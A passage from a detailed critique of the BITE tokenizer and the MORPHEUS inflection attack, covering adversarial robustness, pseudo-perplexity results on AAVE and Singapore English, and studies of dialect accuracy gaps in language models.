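*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) described the same trade-off at about the same time. Its method gives similar words and their misspellings a shared code to protect models from deliberate typing errors. The trade-off is between stability, which means that altered versions of a sentence get the same encoding, and fidelity, which means that the encoding keeps the information a task requires. Encoding every sentence identically would give perfect stability but no fidelity. The dummy symbol gives BITE more stability and less fidelity.

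Inflections are reliable clues in Standard English, so a model trained on it has little reason to learn to ignore them. Extra grammatical information may therefore make the model more vulnerable. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, by Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2022), including Tan, found a related pattern when it tested four models on eight kinds of altered text. The more easily a model learned to identify a kind of alteration, the worse it was at ignoring it in a test. BITE's separate symbols may make a wrong ending easier to identify and therefore harder to ignore.

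In one ablation comparison, the model with the dummy symbol scored 70.68 under attack but 68.85 on the original text. As with the doubtful MultiNLI figure, this is strange because the attack should not have raised the score. The case for the dummy symbol doesn't depend on this comparison, because the attacked MultiNLI and translation scores also support it.

### What the attack can prove

MORPHEUS finds and changes inflections with the NLTK tagger and lemminflect, the same two programs BITE uses to remove them, so the attack mostly produces changes that BITE is built to undo. The attack normally chooses among established English forms, whereas learners also write forms like *goed* and *childs*. The large gains show that BITE works against the kind of change it was designed for, but they do not show how well it would handle such learner forms.

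The researchers did, however, attack the complete system, with BITE in place. MORPHEUS could therefore exploit tagging errors and any combination of inflection symbols that confused the model. It found such weaknesses, since BITE still lost 7 points on MultiNLI. An attack on plain BERT would probably have missed many of them.

In the first version of the paper, Tan and colleagues described the altered sentences as "worst-case" examples of second-language writing for the model under test. This is too strong for a greedy search, which may miss the worst combination. Jones and colleagues express the general problem as an inequality:

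$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x}) = y]\right] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(a(x)) = y]\big].$$

Here $B(x)$ is the set of all permitted alterations of the sentence $x$, $a(x)$ is the one the attack finds, $f$ is the model and $y$ is the right answer. The expression $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test. The left side is the accuracy when a sentence counts as correct only if the model is right on every permitted alteration. The right side is the accuracy that an experiment like Tan's measures, and it can be much higher.

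Jones and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by designing encodings that reduce the possible alterations of a sentence to a small number of cases, then checking every case. BERT with their encoding averaged 71.3 percent accuracy on six tasks against every typing error they allowed. BERT with a spelling corrector averaged 35.3 percent against a simple greedy attack.

A similar check would be difficult for full BITE, because ten eligible words with four forms each allow about a million combinations. With the dummy symbol, each word is either inflected or not, which leaves $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible encodings. A researcher could test all of those for a short sentence, provided the tagger labeled the words correctly.

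A low success rate can also mean that the attack failed to find changes that would fool the model, even though they exist. Tan later studied this problem at Amazon. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can appear robust simply because it reports almost complete confidence in every answer. Attacks usually use shifts in the model's confidence to choose which changes to make to a sentence, so they have little to guide them when that confidence barely changes.

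In one experiment, a model that classified film reviews had 17.82 percent accuracy under an attack that replaces words with synonyms. When Raina and colleagues increased the model's reported confidence without changing its answers, accuracy under attack rose to 54.35 percent. They then had the attacker rescale the confidence to a normal range while searching for synonyms, and accuracy fell back to 17.82 percent. They recommend this rescaling as a routine check on any claim of robustness.

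The 2024 experiments didn't test MORPHEUS or BITE, and no published study seems to have applied the check to BITE. BITE's first-round results came from ordinary fine-tuning, which did not produce extreme confidence in those experiments, so there is no reason to think its main gains are illusory. The check would be more useful for the five-point improvement after the extra epoch, because longer training on the same examples can make a model more confident without making it more robust.

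## Whether it serves speakers of other Englishes better

Besides testing BITE on altered sentences, Tan and colleagues tested it on real interviews in AAVE and posts from a Singaporean forum. They claim that BITE helps a model generalize to dialects with non-standard inflections without any training on those dialects. Their evidence is that the model predicted words in dialect text better with BITE. The experiment didn't test the model on answering dialect speakers' questions or doing any other task for them.

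### The dialect experiment

Tan and colleagues say they found hardly any datasets for specific tasks in AAVE or CSE, so they used pseudo-perplexity instead. It measures how badly a model like BERT predicts hidden words in a text, so lower is better. A score of 10 means roughly that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

They took two copies of BERT-base, one with BITE and one without, and trained both a little further on Wikipedia and a collection of online books. This training text counts as Standard English. They then hid 15 percent of the symbols in each test text at random and added up the model's loss on them. In symbols,

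$$\text{pseudo-perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{L}{0.15 \times N}\right),$$

where $L$ is the total loss and $N$ the number of words in the text.

The AAVE text came from CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African Americans born between 1891 and 2005. Tan and colleagues kept only the interviewees' speech, about 1.1 million words. For CSE, they collected 46 million words from the technical help section of the Hardware Zone forums.

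The BITE model at first did much worse than the ordinary model on both dialects, but it overtook the ordinary model after more training. Its pseudo-perplexity was 9.84 on AAVE, compared with 13.92 for the ordinary model, and 52.67 on CSE, compared with 92.58. On Standard English it was slightly worse, at 7.92 against 7.72. The paper describes BITE's dialect scores as 50 to 65 percent of the ordinary model's, but by these figures its AAVE score is 71 percent.

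CSE scores are far higher than AAVE scores with either model. Tan and colleagues attribute this partly to the influence of Chinese and Austronesian languages on Singlish grammar and vocabulary. They also suspect that the online books included some African American fiction, in which case the model had already seen some AAVE. The subject matter probably contributed too, since a computing forum is full of product names and jargon.

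### How much depends on the word count

Tan and colleagues included BITE's inflection symbols in $N$. For AAVE, this raised $N$ by 15 percent, from 1,144,803 to 1,320,730, while the total loss hardly changed, from 452,269 to 453,031. Nearly all of the improvement on AAVE therefore comes from dividing the loss by a larger $N$.

The table shows the scores with three different divisors. Tan and colleagues report the first two rows. The last row, which is not in their paper, follows from their losses and word counts.

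| What the loss is divided by | AAVE, without → with BITE | CSE, without → with BITE | Standard English, without → with BITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword symbols | 12.90 → 9.18 | 49.10 → 32.02 | 6.34 → 6.07 |
| Words plus BITE's added symbols | 13.92 → 9.84 | 92.58 → 52.67 | 7.72 → 7.92 |
| Original words only | 13.93 → 13.99 | 92.58 → 89.92 | 7.73 → 10.84 |

With the original word counts, BITE makes no real difference on AAVE, helps slightly on CSE and does clear damage on Standard English.

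The CSE figure corrects what is probably a mistake in the paper, which lists a loss of 30,910,290 for the ordinary model and 31,110,740 for BITE. These losses produce the printed perplexities only if they are swapped. If they were right as printed, BITE would be slightly worse on CSE too.

A reviewer had raised much the same problem with an earlier version of the paper, which divided by the number of subword symbols. The reviewer pointed out that such scores aren't comparable between tokenizers that split text differently, whereas scores per word are. Tan and colleagues replied that a common divisor would penalize BITE unfairly, because its longer sequences give the model more symbols to predict. They chose the middle row as a compromise.

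Their reply has some merit, since each extra symbol can add to the loss but never reduce it. But the ordinary model also has to predict the ending when it predicts *walked*. BITE splits the word into *walk* and VBD, and the model can usually use one to predict the other, which should make both easier to predict. Counting the pair as two words then gives BITE credit twice for one English word. The original word count seems a better basis for comparing how well the models predict the same text.

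The version of BITE with a single dummy symbol had the lowest pseudo-perplexity on all three texts. Tan and colleagues suspected that this was because the dummy symbol is so easy to predict, so they trained a model on text reduced to base forms with no added symbols. It scored 13.27 on AAVE and 85.43 on CSE, much closer to the ordinary model's scores. They concluded that easy symbols probably explained the dummy version's large drops in pseudo-perplexity. Easy symbols may also lower ordinary BITE's scores, because a symbol such as VBD is easier to guess than a whole word.

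The base-form test is the best evidence in the experiment that BITE's basic idea helps with dialects, because the word counts are identical. Perplexity fell by 5 percent on AAVE and 8 percent on CSE. Some of that drop may have occurred only because the model no longer had to predict word endings. But perplexity rose slightly on Standard English, from 7.72 to 7.87, so the missing endings can't easily explain the whole improvement. Base forms seem to have made the dialect texts a little more like the text the model was trained on.

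### Habitual *be* and Singlish particles

Reducing words to base forms assumes that an unexpected ending carries little meaning. That is reasonable for "I have try it already", but some forms that look like missing inflections have their own meaning. One AAVE example in the BITE paper, "I be over with my friends", uses what linguists call habitual *be*. It means that the speaker is usually or regularly with their friends, not that they are there now.

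Applying BITE's rules by hand gives these encodings, where VBP marks a present-tense verb that doesn't end in *-s*:

| Sentence | Meaning | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| I am over with my friends | Now | [I, be, VBP, over, with, my, friend, NNS] |
| I be over with my friends | Regularly | [I, be, over, with, my, friend, NNS] |

BITE encodes the two sentences differently only in that the second lacks VBP. A model trained on Standard English has had little chance to learn that this absence means "regularly", and would probably treat the second sentence as a faulty version of the first. Reducing the text to base forms alone makes the two sentences identical.

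People can lose the distinction too. In *VALUE*, a test of language models on AAVE, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) cite "Rolanda bed don't be made up" from the linguist Lisa Green's 2002 textbook. They give the standard equivalent as "Rolanda's bed isn't made", which could describe a single morning.

Other AAVE verb markers are at similar risk. "I done wrote it" means roughly "I had written it", and *done* marks the action as complete. The sentence becomes "I do write it" in base forms. Full BITE would keep the tense labels, but the model would still have to learn what this combination means.

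BITE has no effect on many other dialect features. Singlish speakers use particles such as *lah*, *lor* and *hor* to convey attitude. These have no endings and are not forms of other words, so BITE leaves them unchanged. An AAVE speaker in CORAAL says "my uh, father mother house", where standard English has "my father's mother's house". BITE's noun symbols mark plurals, not possessives, so they can't bring the two phrases closer together. BITE also leaves the double negative in "he don't do nothing".

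### From perplexity to accuracy

A model could be fairer to dialect speakers by predicting their text better, by being as accurate for them as for everyone else, or by giving them more useful help. Tan and colleagues measured only prediction, where a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. With the original word counts, BITE lowers the ratio of AAVE perplexity to Standard English perplexity from 1.8 to 1.3, but it does so by making the model worse at Standard English.

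Perplexity also does not track accuracy closely. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared AAVE with random typing noise in questions on mathematics, logic, programming and planning. Models predicted the next word about equally well on both, but accuracy fell by 3.09 percentage points on AAVE and by at most 1.23 points on the noisy text.

After 2020, researchers made up for the shortage of dialect datasets by rewriting existing tests. For *VALUE*, Ziems and colleagues wrote rules for 11 features of AAVE and applied them to GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. AAVE speakers in Atlanta judged the results and, by majority vote, accepted 97 percent of the changes to inflection. These judgments are better evidence of realism than the MORPHEUS ratings, which came mostly from people who didn't speak the dialects.

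The drops in accuracy were small. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 94.6 percent on judging the sentiment of film reviews in Standard English and 92.0 percent on versions that AAVE speakers had approved or written. Ziems and colleagues also measured how often each feature turned one of the model's correct answers on MultiNLI into a wrong one:

| AAVE feature | Example | Correct answers that became wrong |
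|---|---|---|
| Verb inflection | She study linguistics | 2.88% |
| *Been* and *done* | He been ate | 3.06% |
| Dropped auxiliary verbs | We better than before | 4.20% |
| Relative clauses without *who* or *that* | It's a whole lot of people don't wanna go | 5.86% |
| Vocabulary and spelling | *sista* for *sister* | 5.92% |
| Double negatives | He don't have no camera | 6.88% |

Inflectional variation, which BITE was built to handle, reduced performance the least. But the inflection rule covers only verb agreement, leaving out dropped plurals and most of the other changes MORPHEUS makes. There is also no rule for habitual *be*.

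*VALUE* cites MORPHEUS as one of several adversarial tests and says that dialects have not received the same attention. The distinction is fair, since a dialect's grammar is regular and the changes MORPHEUS makes are not.

In *Multi-VALUE*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to 189 rules and 50 dialects. They set a standard called dialect invariance, which requires a system to perform equally well on every dialect. BERT fell well short on a test of conversational question answering, scoring 77.2 on Standard English questions, 71.2 on AAVE versions and 61.5 on Singapore English versions. Ziems and colleagues suspected that the large drop for Singapore English was due in particular to missing prepositions and the use of *one* to introduce a relative clause, neither of which BITE affects.

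They also trained BERT on questions that their rules had rewritten into Singapore English, which raised its score on that dialect from 61.5 to 74.7 but lowered its Standard English score from 77.2 to 75.7. This weakens one argument for BITE. Tan and colleagues wanted a method that needed no dialect data because so little existed, but rules like these can produce training text for any dialect that linguists have described in enough detail. The text is artificial and probably exaggerates the dialect. The original BERT scored 72.3 on Indian English questions that speakers had checked and corrected, slightly above its 70.8 on the uncorrected versions.

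Wegmann and colleagues used the *Multi-VALUE* rules to test how much the tokenizer matters. They trained a separate BERT model for each of several BPE settings and tested it on four GLUE tasks, both in the original text and in a mixture of five dialects that included AAVE and CSE. Vocabularies from 4,000 to 128,000 entries gave average dialect scores between 78.2 and 79.7, about two points below the scores on the original text. Building the vocabulary from Twitter posts instead of Wikipedia didn't help with dialects. Letting BPE merge pieces across word boundaries was the only setting that did serious harm, reducing the dialect score to 69.8.

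Wegmann and colleagues also point out that a model shouldn't always ignore variation. Software that marks learners' essays has to detect that *try* should be *tried*, and software that identifies an author has to recognize habits of spelling and grammar. On a test of classifying learners' errors, the score rose from 14.1 with a vocabulary of 500 entries to 23.6 with 64,000. BITE keeps most of the information such tasks need, but the dummy-symbol version would lose much of it.

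None of these three studies tested BITE, so its effect on task accuracy in a real dialect, or even a simulated one, remains unmeasured.

### Dialect gaps in current models

Much larger models still do worse on non-standard English, but the size of the gap is disputed. In *Trans-EnV* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite six tests into 18 dialects and 20 kinds of second-language English, then ran seven models on the rewritten tests, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. They report that scores fell by up to 12.5 percent for dialects and 46.3 percent for second-language English.

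The second-language figure is probably much too high. The largest drops came from WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers and guessing gives 50 percent. All seven models averaged below 50 percent on the second-language versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, fell from 91.1 percent to about 44. A model that only found the English difficult should do no worse than chance, so the rewriting probably removed or changed something the answer depended on. Lee and colleagues used a second model to reject rewrites that altered the meaning, but when people checked a sample, about one in six of the rewrites it had accepted did not preserve the meaning.

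The dialect results are more believable. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, o4-mini scored 89.3 percent in Standard English and 87.7 percent in AAVE. One model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored slightly higher in AAVE.

Yang found lower accuracy on AAVE in every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In an experiment directly relevant to BITE, Yang also tested whether subword tokenizers cause this gap. If they do, the gap should shrink when a model receives text as single characters. Across nine smaller models, it narrowed in four and widened in five.

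This is evidence against the tokenizer as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from BITE. The nine models were trained on ordinary subwords and given the character version only when answering, whereas a model using BITE is trained on the new encoding. Still, the result makes it less likely that changing the tokenizer alone would close the gap. Yang found differences between the dialects at every stage examined, including the models' basic training and the scoring systems used to refine their answers.

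Equal accuracy wouldn't guarantee equal service either. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly understand dialectal English but reply only in a standard, US-leaning variety. In its experiments with Australian, Indian and Northern British English, some kinds of training visibly changed how a model wrote without affecting its benchmark scores. BITE would do little to help, since decoding its symbols would also tend to produce standard forms.

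*DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even Claude Opus 4.1 had trouble identifying and writing different Englishes. It argues that a model can't reliably understand users if it can't tell whether they speak, say, Nigerian or Philippine English. This claim is too strong, because people often understand a speaker whose accent or dialect they can't place. But if a user wants a reply in their own variety, the model does need to recognize it.

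Many second-language users instead want help writing more standard English. Zhou and colleagues based their test on real requests for writing help. The models didn't copy users' spelling mistakes, but their answers echoed the vocabulary and style of the request, so the people who most needed fluent text got less fluent text. Correcting the inflections in a request would not solve most of this problem.
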